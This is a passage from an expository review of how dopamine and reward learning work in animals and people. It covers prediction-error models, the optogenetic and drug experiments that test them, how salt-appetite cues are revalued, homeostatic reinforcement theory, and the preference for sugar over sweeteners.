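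A full second of stimulation lasts several times longer than a natural burst. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, copied the natural response of about 200 milliseconds in mice and found that it was enough to reinforce an action. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, rodents also learn actions that reduce artificial inhibition of their dopamine neurons. *Recent advances* describes monkeys that saw one picture before juice and another before the same juice plus dopamine stimulation. Their dopamine neurons began to respond more strongly to the second picture, and the monkeys learned to prefer it within 20 to 25 repetitions.

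### What the stimulation taught

The laser might have made the sugar water itself more rewarding. In the formula, adding 0.5 to r has the same immediate effect as adding 0.5 to the error, so the blocking experiment alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Steinberg and colleagues let rats drink two flavours of sugar water and stimulated their dopamine neurons only while they drank one of them. Afterwards the rats liked both flavours equally, which counts against a lasting increase in the value of the drink. Rats whose dopamine neurons responded to the laser would also poke their noses into a hole to turn it on. A positive error after each poke would produce this behaviour, but so would finding the stimulation rewarding in itself.

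It is also unclear what the rats learned about the light. They may have attached a cached value to it, or they may have learned that sugar water follows it and gone to the port because they wanted the sugar water. Either would bring them to the port, and the researchers did not devalue the sugar water to tell the two apart. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments in which researchers stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned which events followed which, both with and without reward. In each experiment, the cues before the stimulation gained no value of their own, but the rats did associate them with the events that came next.

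That result is a problem for the claim that a dopamine burst simply adds value to whatever came before it, but it does not weaken the evidence that dopamine causes learning. A burst could help the animal learn which events lead to which others, and the animal could then use that knowledge in model-based evaluation to decide whether to act.

### Dopamine drugs and money

Researchers cannot normally put optical fibres into people's brains, so most causal evidence in humans comes from drugs. In *Dopamine-dependent prediction errors underpin reward-seeking behaviour in humans*, Pessiglione, Seymour and colleagues (2006) gave 13 healthy volunteers L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, and 13 others haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. Another 13 had taken a placebo in an initial study. The volunteers repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols. In one pair, the better symbol won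 £1 on 80% of trials and the worse one on 20%. Another pair used the same odds for losing £1, and a third involved no money.

The L-DOPA group won an average of £66.70, against £61.00 for the haloperidol group. The L-DOPA group lost £26.70 and the haloperidol group £28.90, which was not a significant difference. In brain scans, activity in the striatum followed reward prediction errors, and on winning trials it varied more strongly under L-DOPA than under haloperidol. The researchers converted the size of this response into money, counting a £1 win as £1 in the placebo group. The same win counted as £1.29 under L-DOPA and £0.71 under haloperidol. A standard learning model using those two values, with everything else unchanged, reproduced the difference in choices.

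With a reward of 1.29, the model's values for the two winning symbols settle around 1.03 and 0.26, a gap of 0.77. With a reward of 0.71, they settle around 0.57 and 0.14, a gap of 0.43. The model chooses partly at random, and a wider gap makes it choose the better symbol more often. However, increasing every reward by the same factor has exactly the same effect on the model's choices as making them less random, so we cannot tell from the choices alone whether the drugs changed learning or how consistently people used what they had learned. The argument that they changed learning relies on the brain scans, which measure blood oxygen in the striatum rather than dopamine itself.

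The result has not replicated well. In *Dopamine regulates decision thresholds in human reinforcement learning in males*, Chakroun, Wiehler and colleagues (2023) tried to repeat the winning part of the experiment with 31 men, who each took L-DOPA, haloperidol and a placebo on different occasions. The men won an average of 39.7 times under L-DOPA, 39.6 under haloperidol and 40.8 under placebo. The researchers found no convincing sign of the earlier effect in the men's choices or in their brains' error signals. The new study used higher doses and left out the trials with losses, either of which might explain the failure to replicate.

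*L-DOPA and oxytocin influence the neural correlates of performance monitoring* also failed to find stronger error signals under L-DOPA. It notes that the original increase was relative to haloperidol, not placebo, and that the same volunteers had shown weaker responses to positive errors under L-DOPA in another task. The direction of haloperidol's effect is also uncertain. Chakroun and colleagues explain that low doses may increase dopamine release by blocking the receptors through which dopamine neurons inhibit themselves. The 2006 experiment is therefore suggestive, but the evidence that dopamine drives learning is much stronger in rats than in people.

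### Ramps and the effort to act

In 2013, researchers found that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects. Under the simple theory, an expected reward should produce no prediction error during the approach. The climb looks more like value itself, or like a rising motivation to reach the reward.

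Dudhabhate and Costa describe a reply that keeps the prediction error but changes how value depends on distance. If γ = 0.9 and a path ends in a reward of 1, an animal with correct predictions assigns values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 to the last four places before the reward. The error at each step is then 0, for example 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729. If the brain instead squares those values, value climbs more steeply near the end. The values become about 0.531, 0.656, 0.81 and 1, and the errors form a ramp of about 0.059, 0.073 and 0.090. Ordinary learning would gradually remove these errors by raising the earlier values, so the explanation also needs a reason why the distortion persists.

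*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (Floeder, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) links dopamine ramps in mice to the timescales of their environment. A fixed distortion of distance would not predict this by itself. But a prediction-error theory could let the discount factor γ adapt to how quickly events happen, so this dependence on timescale does not rule the theory out.

Dopamine might also change behaviour immediately, by making an animal more willing to act, whereas a prediction error affects only later behaviour. Chakroun and colleagues cite evidence that mice with more available dopamine respond at a higher rate even when they are not learning anything. In their own experiment, both drugs lowered the volunteers' decision thresholds, meaning the men needed less evidence before choosing. Researchers who measured only winnings could easily mistake such an effect for a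 change in learning.

The clearest evidence against the idea that brief bursts of dopamine drive action directly comes from experiments in which researchers matched artificial stimulation to natural levels of dopamine release. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) review experiments of this kind on dopamine from the substantia nigra in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*. The stimulation neither triggered movements nor made them more vigorous, but it did teach the animals to prefer a place or repeat a movement. These results are weaker evidence about drugs that change dopamine levels for hours, and dopamine could well affect learning on one timescale and effort on another.

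### Errors about things that are worth nothing

The temporal-difference rule reduces everything about the future to one number, so if an animal expects one drink and gets another it likes equally well, the prediction error should be 0. But Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons can respond to such a switch.

*Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) tested a more extreme case, using a procedure called sensory preconditioning. A rat first learns that one neutral cue, such as a tone, comes before another, such as a click. Later the click comes before food. In the final test the rat hears the tone, which has never been paired with food, and can infer that food may follow. During the first stage there is no reward to predict, so r and every V are 0, and a value-based error must also be 0. Yet dopamine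 release in two parts of the striatum tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues and, once the food appeared, errors in predicting reward.

This experiment distinguishes a signal about food alone from one about a wider range of events. It doesn't show what the dopamine released in the first stage did, because the researchers recorded it without changing it. A defender of the reward account could also reply that new or informative events are slightly rewarding in themselves, as the monkeys' preference for advance information might suggest. The stimulation experiments that created associations without adding value are harder to explain this way.

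A single burst could not convey to the rest of the brain which prediction was wrong. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* reports recordings in rats that suggest a group of neurons could carry this information. The pattern of firing across a small group identified which sensory event the rat had mispredicted, though individual neurons and overall averages revealed little about it. Scans of the human midbrain contained the same kind of information.

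Some theorists keep the temporal-difference rule but run several copies of it at once, each with a different prediction and its own error. Others propose that dopamine corrects the animal's whole model of which events lead to which. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is in a transition that will either greatly improve the original theory or replace it. Costa led the sensory preconditioning study, so he has a stake in the argument, but there are now many findings that a single value signal cannot explain.

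### Learning backwards from the reward

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more radical change. In its model, ANCCR, the animal starts from a reward and looks back for whatever might have caused it, whereas in temporal-difference learning it starts from a cue and predicts what will follow.

Suppose that a tone sounds 20 times an hour and juice arrives 10 times, always just after a tone. Juice then follows half the tones, and a tone comes before every juice delivery. The second figure alone doesn't show that the tone predicts juice, because a fan that runs all day also comes before every delivery. The learner therefore has to compare how often the tone comes before juice with how often it comes before a randomly chosen moment. The tone comes before juice more often than before a random moment, whereas the fan comes before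 both equally often. If the learner also knows how common the tone and the juice are, it can use the second figure to calculate the first: 100% × 10/20 = 50%.

On this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. This account and the temporal-difference account predict much of the same behaviour in simple experiments, because whatever causes juice to arrive usually also predicts it. Researchers have therefore looked for situations in which the two theories differ. Jeong and colleagues ran eight tests in mice and concluded that all eight results fitted their model and went against the temporal-difference account.

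One such difference concerns the spacing of rewards. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. By that rule, mice would learn as much in an hour from six rewards spaced ten minutes apart as from 60 rewards spaced a minute apart. The same rule held for punishments and for the rate at which dopamine responses changed. In the temporal-difference examples given earlier, by contrast, each trial corrects a fixed fraction α of the error, so more trials in an hour should mean more learning.

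ANCCR explains this naturally. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes a model in which the animal's memory of earlier events fades at a rate that depends on the interval between rewards, so the relevant timescale is relative. The finding is strong evidence against any model with a fixed amount of learning per trial. It is weaker evidence against prediction errors in general, because a temporal-difference learner whose α increased with the time between rewards could show the same pattern. Defenders of temporal-difference learning would then have to explain why α increases with that interval.

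Another test adds extra rewards after a mouse has learned that a tone predicts juice. The experimenter gives additional juice between the tones, either without warning or announced by a different cue. A temporal-difference learner's response to the tone should fall more when the extra juice is unannounced, because that juice raises the value of the background and makes the tone's arrival less of an improvement. Juice with its own cue has much less effect on the background. A learner that only looks back would register, in both versions, that the tone now precedes a smaller share of the rewards.

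Qian and colleagues made this comparison and found that unannounced juice weakened the response to the tone more than juice announced by a second cue, which they took as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* disputes this conclusion on the grounds that an animal may begin to treat cues as alike if they come before the same juice. In the version with a second cue, every juice would then still follow "some cue", and this general association would protect the original one. The objection is plausible, but it adds an assumption to the retrospective theory. The two accounts will remain hard to separate on this task until someone measures how much the animals confuse the cues, or uses cues they do not confuse.

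### Errors in predicting actions

Greenstreet and colleagues studied dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rear part, where dopamine appears to follow the animal's own actions. Their mice heard a burst of tones and had to choose a port on the left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or low. The researchers propose that dopamine in this region carries an action prediction error, the difference between what the mouse does and what the circuit predicted it would do. If a mouse goes left when the predicted probability of that action was 50%, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once the predicted probability rises to 95%, the error is only 0.05, regardless of the size of the reward.

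Several results match this idea. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and this response shrank as they learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in how the mice moved. The response grew again in six trained mice when an unfamiliar noise replaced one of the usual sounds. Giving the mice more or less water than they expected made no significant difference to the response in the tail, but dopamine in the ventral striatum changed as a reward prediction error would.

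The researchers also stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice made their choices. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose the side paired with stimulation. The stimulation did not make them choose that side on the trials when it was delivered, and they did not seek out or avoid a place where they received it. Stimulating the ventral striatum at the same moment had no significant effect on their choices. These results suggest that the dopamine signal in the tail strengthens an action rather than triggering movement or acting as a reward.

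A learner with only action prediction errors would be useless because it would repeat whatever it happened to do. In the researchers' computer model, reward prediction errors first teach the correct choice, and action prediction errors then strengthen it through repetition. This model learned faster than one with reward prediction errors alone. In the mice, switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum made little difference early in training, but had a consistent effect once the mice were choosing correctly on more than about 65% of trials.

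The same region also responds to threats such as a puff of air, and the experiment does not show whether separate groups of neurons carry the two signals. The researchers found reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum, as expected, so the experiment does not challenge their existence there. But it raises the possibility that overtrained rats keep pressing for devalued food because of a tendency to press that involves no prediction of reward, rather than because of cached values. The devaluation test cannot distinguish these explanations, because the rats would keep pressing in either case.

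### What counts as reward

A theory of motivation must explain how experience can make a neutral thing attractive. Reward prediction errors could do this directly. Prediction errors about neutral events, or a backward search for causes, could do it by teaching an animal or person what leads to food or money, and action prediction errors could then maintain the resulting behaviour. The debate over what dopamine encodes therefore has little bearing on whether people can acquire new motives, but it does matter for how those motives respond when circumstances change.

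None of these mechanisms determines what is rewarding in the first place. Schultz gave his monkeys juice because monkeys will work for it, and the recordings show how dopamine neurons respond once the brain treats juice as a reward. In Steinberg and colleagues' experiment, the laser bypassed that judgement, and the rats learned about a light because of a burst of firing caused by the laser rather than the sugar water. The neurons that receive dopamine apparently cannot distinguish bursts caused by something useful to the animal from other bursts.

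Money raises the same difficulty. Pessiglione and colleagues told volunteers they would keep their winnings, but paid everyone the same fixed sum. Their model gave each £1 win a reward of 1. The striatum responded as the model predicted, but it would have done so whether the volunteers had come to value money for itself or were thinking of what they could buy with it. Dopamine recordings can show that an outcome was better than expected, but explaining why it was good at all requires other evidence, such as how an animal responds to the outcome when it first encounters it or after its bodily needs change.

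## Salt cues and bodily need

The state of the body can affect how rewarding an outcome is. Rats avoid very salty water when they have enough sodium but drink it eagerly when they are short of it. Laboratory rats eat plenty of salt and almost never run short, so researchers can teach a rat that a cue leads to salt and then make the rat need salt for the first time. If its response to the cue changes before it tastes salt again, it cannot have learned the new response from salt that tasted good.

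### From avoiding the lever to nibbling it

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. Nothing the rat did, including pressing a lever, affected the squirts.

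Over at least 50 pairings of the first lever with salt, the rats learned to turn away when that lever appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it. The researchers then injected two drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium shortage, and the next day they presented the levers again without any squirts.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the spot before the lever had come out.

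The rats approached the sugar lever no more than before and still ignored the third lever, which suggests that the drugs didn't just make them more active or more interested in levers of any kind. Robinson and Berridge accept that experience with the sugar lever might have helped the rats to treat a lever as attractive, but that would not explain why only the salt lever became more attractive.

Later the same day, the researchers let salt follow the lever again. The rats stuck out their tongues and licked their paws, which are signs of liking, 40 times as much as on any previous day, and their signs of disgust fell by more than half. The salt now tasted good to them, but they had approached the lever before they could find this out. Tasting the salt did not make the lever any more attractive. That night the rats also drank 20.67 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml in their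 normal state.

The rats then had free access to salt for five days, and their sodium returned to normal. When the salt lever next appeared, again without a squirt, it attracted them much less and partly repelled them again, even though they had not tasted the 9% solution since the day they liked it.

In 21 other rats, the researchers counted cells containing Fos, a protein that marks recent activity in neurons. The lever and the salt appetite together raised the count in part of the nucleus accumbens by 1,700% over normal. They also raised it by more than 450% in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie, while the appetite alone produced no significant rise there. The groups were very small, and a reported rise in the orbitofrontal cortex was not statistically significant (p = 0.111). Fos does not show whether the active cells released dopamine.

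### What a cached value predicts

Suppose the salt squirt triggers a reward of −1 and the learner uses the temporal-difference rule with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. For simplicity, the salt comes immediately after the lever. The lever's value falls to −0.5 after one pairing, −0.75 after two and −0.875 after three. After 50 pairings it is almost exactly −1.

The injections change the reward that salt would trigger, say from −1 to 1. They do not change the stored value of the lever, because the rat sees no lever and tastes no salt while the drugs take effect. When the lever next appears, its value is still −1, so the rat should turn away from it.

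When no salt arrives during the test, the first error is 0 − (−1) = 1, and the lever's value rises to −0.5. It is −0.25 after the second appearance and about −0.001 after the tenth. A cached value could therefore explain why a rat gradually stopped avoiding the lever, but not why it approached. If salt did arrive, the first error would be 1 − (−1) = 2. The value would reach 0 after one pairing and 0.5 after two, so the rat would be attracted to the lever only after tasting the salt again.

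A cached learner could also keep separate values for different bodily states. The lever combined with a salt appetite would then be a new situation. Its value would be 0, or −1 if the value carried over from the familiar situation, and neither value would attract the rat.

The test after recovery is also a problem for caching, but in the opposite direction. When the rats last encountered the lever, pleasant salt followed it, which should have raised the lever's cached value. Nothing had happened at the lever since then to lower that value.

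The salt appetite may not have been entirely new. The rats may have been slightly short of sodium at some time, and their ordinary food may have tasted slightly salty, so they could have learned that saltiness is better when sodium is low. But they had never seen the lever in that condition, so they would still have had to connect the lever with saltiness and saltiness with their present need. They could not have done this with a cached value alone, because it contains no record of saltiness.

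### Predicting the taste

In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) propose that the rats evaluated the lever using a model of what it leads to. Pavlovian responses are those that a cue triggers whether or not they achieve anything, such as nibbling a lever that has never delivered salt. Many theorists had assumed that such responses depend only on cached values.

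On this account, the lever brings the salty taste to mind, and the brain works out what that taste is worth in the body's present state:

V(lever, bodily state) = r(salty taste, bodily state)

With the numbers used above, the lever is worth −1 when sodium is normal and 1 when it is low. This explains why the change was immediate, affected only the salt lever and partly reversed when the rats recovered.

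However, many model-based theories would also fail here. In these theories, an animal predicts an outcome and then recalls how good it was in the past. The rats' only memories of the 9% solution were unpleasant, so recalling them would also have led to avoidance. The brain must somehow apply the reward function to a taste it is only predicting.

Dayan and Berridge suggest that the simplest way to do this may be Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution, in which the cue activates some of the brain areas that the outcome would activate and so acquires some of the outcome's attraction. Pigeons, for example, peck a lit key differently depending on whether it predicts food or water. The animal doesn't mistake the cue for the outcome, though. When another rat's appearance predicts food, a hungry rat grooms its companion rather than trying to eat it.

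This kind of evaluation may not need much sophisticated brain machinery, since rats can still adjust what they have learned about salt to a new salt appetite after surgeons remove their cortex. Even so, Dayan and Berridge wrote that nobody had yet proposed a complete algorithm for the calculation.

However, some cues stay attractive after their outcome loses value. Dayan and Berridge point out that the animal need not be using a cached value in these cases. With long training, its prediction may broaden from a particular food to "something tasty", and making one food unpleasant might then have little effect on that prediction.

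The rats in the salt experiment had to learn that the lever led to a salty taste, but they had no obvious opportunity to learn that strong saltiness becomes good when sodium is low, so that part of the reward function is probably innate. Combining a learned cue with an innate response to need would be useful in the wild, where an animal may come across salt long before it needs any. Robinson and Berridge mention reports of Kenyan elephants that had chewed salty rock in a volcanic cave and later followed the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the cave.

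### A factor for the state of the body

An earlier proposal by McClure, Daw and Montague equated the "wanting" that a cue triggers with its cached value. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, kept the cached value but added a factor, κ (kappa), for the present state of the body. Incentive salience is Berridge's technical term for this "wanting". The model has two versions:

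wanting = κ × r + γV(next)

wanting = r + log κ + γV(next)

Here r is the learned value of the reward that comes directly with the cue, and V(next) is the learned value of whatever follows. κ is always positive. According to *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, it is above 1 when the animal is more deprived than it was in training, and below 1 when it is less deprived. If the level of deprivation has not changed, κ is 1 and both versions give the ordinary learned value.

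Zhang and colleagues simulated an unpleasant salt cue whose value had fallen to about −1.25. If a salt appetite raises κ to 5 and nothing else follows the salt, the first version multiplies the value by κ, giving 5 × −1.25 = −6.25, and the cue becomes even more repulsive. The second version adds the natural logarithm of κ, giving −1.25 + 1.61 = 0.36, and the cue becomes attractive, as it would for any κ above about 3.5. The first version therefore suits cases where a need makes something good better, while the second can explain how a need makes something bad good.

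A negative multiplier could also turn bad into good, but it would reverse the order of similar outcomes. Suppose three salt solutions, from mildest to strongest, have values of −0.5, −1 and −1.5. Multiplying by −1 would make the worst solution the best. Adding 2 gives 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so all three become good and the mildest still has the highest value. Zhang and colleagues consider the additive result more realistic.

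Recordings from the ventral pallidum, a brain area that receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, fit the model. Rats learned that one tone came before intensely salty water and another before sugar water. When the rats had a salt appetite for the first time, but before they had tasted salt again, neurons in this area responded to the salt tone at least as strongly as to the sugar tone. Rats cannot approach and nibble a tone, so the response did not simply reflect those movements. The response doesn't show that the tone's value changed from negative to positive, because neurons cannot fire at a rate below zero. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a rise from no "wanting" to strong "wanting" might look the same.

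The model makes a more specific prediction when two cues precede a reward in sequence. Suppose sugar is worth 1 and γ = 0.9. In the normal state, the first cue is worth 0.9 and the second is worth 1. If a drug raises κ to 2, the multiplicative version raises the second cue to 2 but leaves the first at 0.9, because no reward immediately follows it. Zhang and colleagues report this pattern in rats. Amphetamine mainly strengthened the response of neurons in the ventral pallidum to the second cue.

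Dayan and Berridge point out that the formula describes the change in "wanting" without explaining how the brain produces it. To apply the κ for salt to the salt lever and not to the sugar lever, the brain must know which taste each lever predicts. It must also separate the reward that comes directly with the cue from everything expected later, whereas a cached value combines them in one number. The formula therefore depends on a model of the world, which caching is supposed to make unnecessary. It also doesn't specify how large κ should be for a given shortage of sodium, so it is easier to fit the formula to the change in the rats' behaviour than to predict the change with it.

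### Rats that had to eat the food again

In a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine, rats trained to press a lever for food while hungry kept pressing when they were full. This seems to show the opposite of the salt experiment. The full rats pressed less only if they had already eaten that food while full. Psychologists call this incentive learning, because the animal learns through experience how much an outcome is worth in a particular bodily state.

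The effect also occurs in the other direction. When rats had learned to press while full and were later tested hungry, they pressed slowly, even though they now needed the food.

In a related experiment on thirst, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and to pull a chain for food pellets. The researchers then tested the rats when they were thirsty, with neither action producing anything. Only rats that had drunk the sugar water while thirsty, before they ever saw the lever, favoured the lever over the chain.

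A cached value for pressing the lever cannot explain this, because drinking sugar water in a cage without a lever would not change that value. The rats must have known that the lever produced sugar water, but they apparently had no memory of how good sugar water is to a thirsty rat. When the sugar water was weaker, rats favoured the lever even if they had never drunk sugar water while thirsty. Anthony Dickinson and Balleine suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had often drunk while thirsty.

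Balleine's rats therefore relied on how good the outcome had been before, while the rats in the salt experiment responded to a value they could not have learned from their past experience of the salt.

### Different routes for cues and actions

One proposed reconciliation is that the brain revalues cues and chosen actions through different processes. A cue that predicts salt becomes attractive as soon as the body needs salt, but a decision to press a lever depends on what the animal remembers about the outcome. To update that memory, the animal has to experience the outcome while in its new bodily state.

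Balleine's own results offer some support. To get the food, his rats had to press the lever and then open a flap in front of the food tray. The full rats that kept pressing mostly left the flap closed. Those trained while full and tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. In both groups, the rats immediately adjusted their flap opening to their hunger, but not their lever pressing. The sight or smell of the tray may have acted as a cue for food, whereas the rats were away from the tray when they chose to press the lever.

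Dickinson and his colleagues tested the idea more directly with salt. For one group of rats, pressing a lever gave access to salty water, while plain water was available without pressing. For the other group, this was reversed. The researchers then induced a salt appetite and disconnected the lever. If the rats pressed because pressing had produced salt, the first group should have pressed more. Both groups pressed equally often, although how much they pressed depended on the salt appetite and on how much salty water they had encountered in the cage. The cage had apparently become a cue for salt that encouraged pressing, regardless of which water the lever had provided.

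Drugs also affect the two processes differently. According to Dayan and Berridge, blocking dopamine receptors reduces the motivating power of cues, and stimulating dopamine with drugs increases it. Rats whose dopamine receptors are blocked can still learn an outcome's new value by tasting it.

But cues and actions often differ in how close they are to the outcome. In the salt experiment, the squirt came as soon as the lever withdrew, whereas Balleine's rats had to press, walk to the tray and open the flap. In 1995, Balleine and colleagues studied sequences of actions and found that incentive learning mattered more for actions further from the food. Distance could explain part of the contrast between the two experiments, as well as why opening the flap differed from pressing. It does not easily explain why the two groups with the salty water pressed equally.

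Daw and colleagues offered another explanation, based on their theory that the less uncertain estimate controls behavior. The rat's model of the world may already supply the new value of the food, but with great uncertainty because the bodily state is new. The old habit therefore controls behavior until the rat eats the food and the uncertainty falls. Dayan and Berridge add that predictions from cues may be less uncertain, because the animal doesn't also have to estimate whether its own action will work. Responses to cues and learned actions could then depend on the same knowledge and differ only in how easily that knowledge comes to control behavior.

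Dayan and Berridge left the question open in 2014. They suggested altering the signals that the prefrontal cortex sends to dopamine neurons and checking whether a salt cue still becomes attractive immediately. The experiment with salty and plain water is good evidence that cues can drive pressing without a decision to obtain salt, but it does not show that the brain has two separate stores of knowledge about value.

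### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, try to derive reward from the body's needs. They start from the body's set points for things such as temperature, water and sodium. Drive is the distance between the body's present state and its set points, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces that distance:

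reward = drive before − drive after

An outcome that takes the body further from its set points has a negative reward. The full formula for drive is

drive = (sum of |set point − present level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The sum covers all the needs in the model, and n and m control how steeply drive rises with distance. With a single need and n = m = 1, drive is the distance from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin prefer n to be larger than m, so that large shortages count disproportionately more. For example, with n = 4 and m = 2, drive for a single need is the distance squared.

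Suppose that a salty drink adds 4 units of sodium, and that 0 is the set point:

| Sodium before | Sodium after | Reward if drive is the distance | Reward if drive is the distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 100 − 36 = 64 |
| −4 | 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 16 − 0 = 16 |
| −1 | 3 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 9 = −8 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 − 4 = −4 | 0 − 16 = −16 |

The same drink is rewarding to a rat that is short of sodium and punishing to one that has enough. In the last column, the reward is also much larger when the rat is very short of sodium than when it is slightly short.

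Other needs reduce the reward. If the rat in the first row is also 10 units short of water, and the drink affects only its sodium, drive falls from about 141 to 106, so the reward is about 35 instead of 64. Keramati and Gutkin link this to evidence that one strong need can suppress the pursuit of another, as hunger suppresses interest in sex.

They also prove that maximising reward in this model is equivalent to keeping the body close to its set points, provided later rewards count for less. Suppose that drive starts at 10. One route brings it straight to 0, for a reward of 10. Another raises it to 20 and then brings it to 0, for rewards of −10 and 20. Without discounting, both add up to 10, and the learner has no reason to avoid the dangerous route. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the second route is worth only −10 + 18 = 8.

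The model can also explain why animals prepare for a need before it arises. In one experiment, animals received a cue before daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop faded over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had apparently learned to warm up in advance. In the model, warming up is rewarding because it reduces the later departure from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin argue that the incentive salience formula cannot explain this, because the body is still at its normal temperature when the cue appears, so there is no deviation for κ to reflect.

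A drink takes time to change the level of sodium in the body, but dopamine neurons respond immediately to an unexpected food reward. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain estimates the effect of food or drink from its taste and other sensations in the mouth. This estimate can be wrong. Rats short of sodium like lithium chloride as much as ordinary salt, probably because the nerve fibres that detect sodium on the tongue also respond to lithium. The rats find lithium chloride rewarding even though it does not restore the missing sodium, which is the need that this reward evolved to serve.

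Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, applied the model to this behaviour. They adjusted its settings until simulated rats short of sodium preferred sodium to potassium as strongly as real rats do. The simulated rats then treated sodium and lithium alike, and their prediction errors for salty tastes rose and fell with their need, as dopamine responses do in real rats. The preference for sodium over potassium is weak evidence for the model because the researchers fitted it to that preference. The match with dopamine is better evidence, although it concerns salt that the rats tasted and not a cue for salt.

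The formula can explain the salt experiment if the learner predicts the taste and then calculates its reward for the body's current state. Keramati and Gutkin outline a model-based version that does this. If the lever signals a drink worth 4 units of sodium, its value in the squared version is −16 for a rat at its set point and 64 for a rat that is 10 units short. The rat should avoid the lever in the first state and approach it in the second, even if it hasn't tasted the salt in between. A rat that had only cached the lever's value would still value it at −16 and keep avoiding it.

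The same model-based version fails to explain Balleine's experiment. It would assign little or no value to more food for a full rat, so it predicts that the rat would stop pressing at once. The formula explains what the rats learned by eating while full, since the food then brought them no closer to their set points, but it doesn't explain why they had to eat the food to learn this.

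## Sweet taste without calories

People drink sugar substitutes every day. One of them, sucralose, is made by chemically altering table sugar (sucrose), and it tastes sweet but provides no usable energy. Sweetness is innately rewarding because it signals energy. Sweeteners repeatedly trigger that reward without supplying the energy, so they can show whether learning corrects the error.

### Liking at birth

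Newborns make different faces when they taste sweet, sour and bitter solutions, and according to the review *The Influence of Taste Liking*, their sucking follows the same pattern. In *Intrauterine Growth Restriction and the Fetal Programming of the Hedonic Response*, Ayres, Agranonik and colleagues (2012) filmed 16 one-day-old premature infants as they tasted sucrose solution or water. Infants who had grown better in the womb seemed to enjoy the sucrose more in the first 15 seconds (r = 0.864). These infants had hardly been fed, so they had little chance to learn from milk that sweetness brings energy. The correlation suggests that an innate liking for sweetness can vary between newborns, although 16 infants are too few to tell how much.

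The liking persists through the first year. *The sweet tooth of infancy* reports a preference score for 319 French infants, based on how much sweet solution and water they drank. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and the average was 0.56 at three months and 0.58 at six and twelve months. The standard deviation at three months was 0.12, so if the scores followed a normal curve, about three infants in ten preferred the water.

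Early experience of sweet food does not seem to change the preference much. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* describes ten intervention studies of sweetness in the mother's diet before birth or in the infant's first six months. Seven found no effect on what the children later ate.

### Mice that cannot taste sugar

Taste is not the only thing that makes sugar rewarding. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) found that mice lacking a gene needed to detect sweetness still developed a strong preference for sucrose solution. Drinking it released dopamine in their ventral striatum, as tasty food does in ordinary mice, and single neurons there became more sensitive to calorie intake. Sucralose produced neither the preference nor the dopamine release, so the mice were not responding to a remaining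 trace of sweetness.

*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports a similar experiment, in which mice that could not taste sweetness received sucrose on one side of a cage and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Two control groups later preferred the sucrose side (70% and 79%). A third group, which also lacked a set of neurons in the hypothalamus, showed no preference (50%). The same researchers had earlier found that mice preferred sucralose to sucrose only when a laser activated their dopamine neurons as they drank the sucralose. This activation apparently replaced whatever sugar normally adds after the taste.

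According to FoodNavigator's *Craving for calories trump taste in brain's battle for nutrients* (2016), a team at Yale later reported that the ventral striatum responds to sweetness and the dorsal striatum to nutrients, and that energy takes priority over sweetness when the two conflict. This separation cannot be complete, because de Araujo and colleagues had already found responses to sugar in the ventral striatum of mice that could not taste it.

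### A sensor in the gut

The signal that follows the taste begins in the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) studied cells in the duodenum's lining that connect directly to the vagus nerve, which runs to the brainstem. When they put sugar or sweetener straight into the duodenum of anaesthetised mice, the nerve responded within seconds. The response disappeared when they silenced the gut cells with light.

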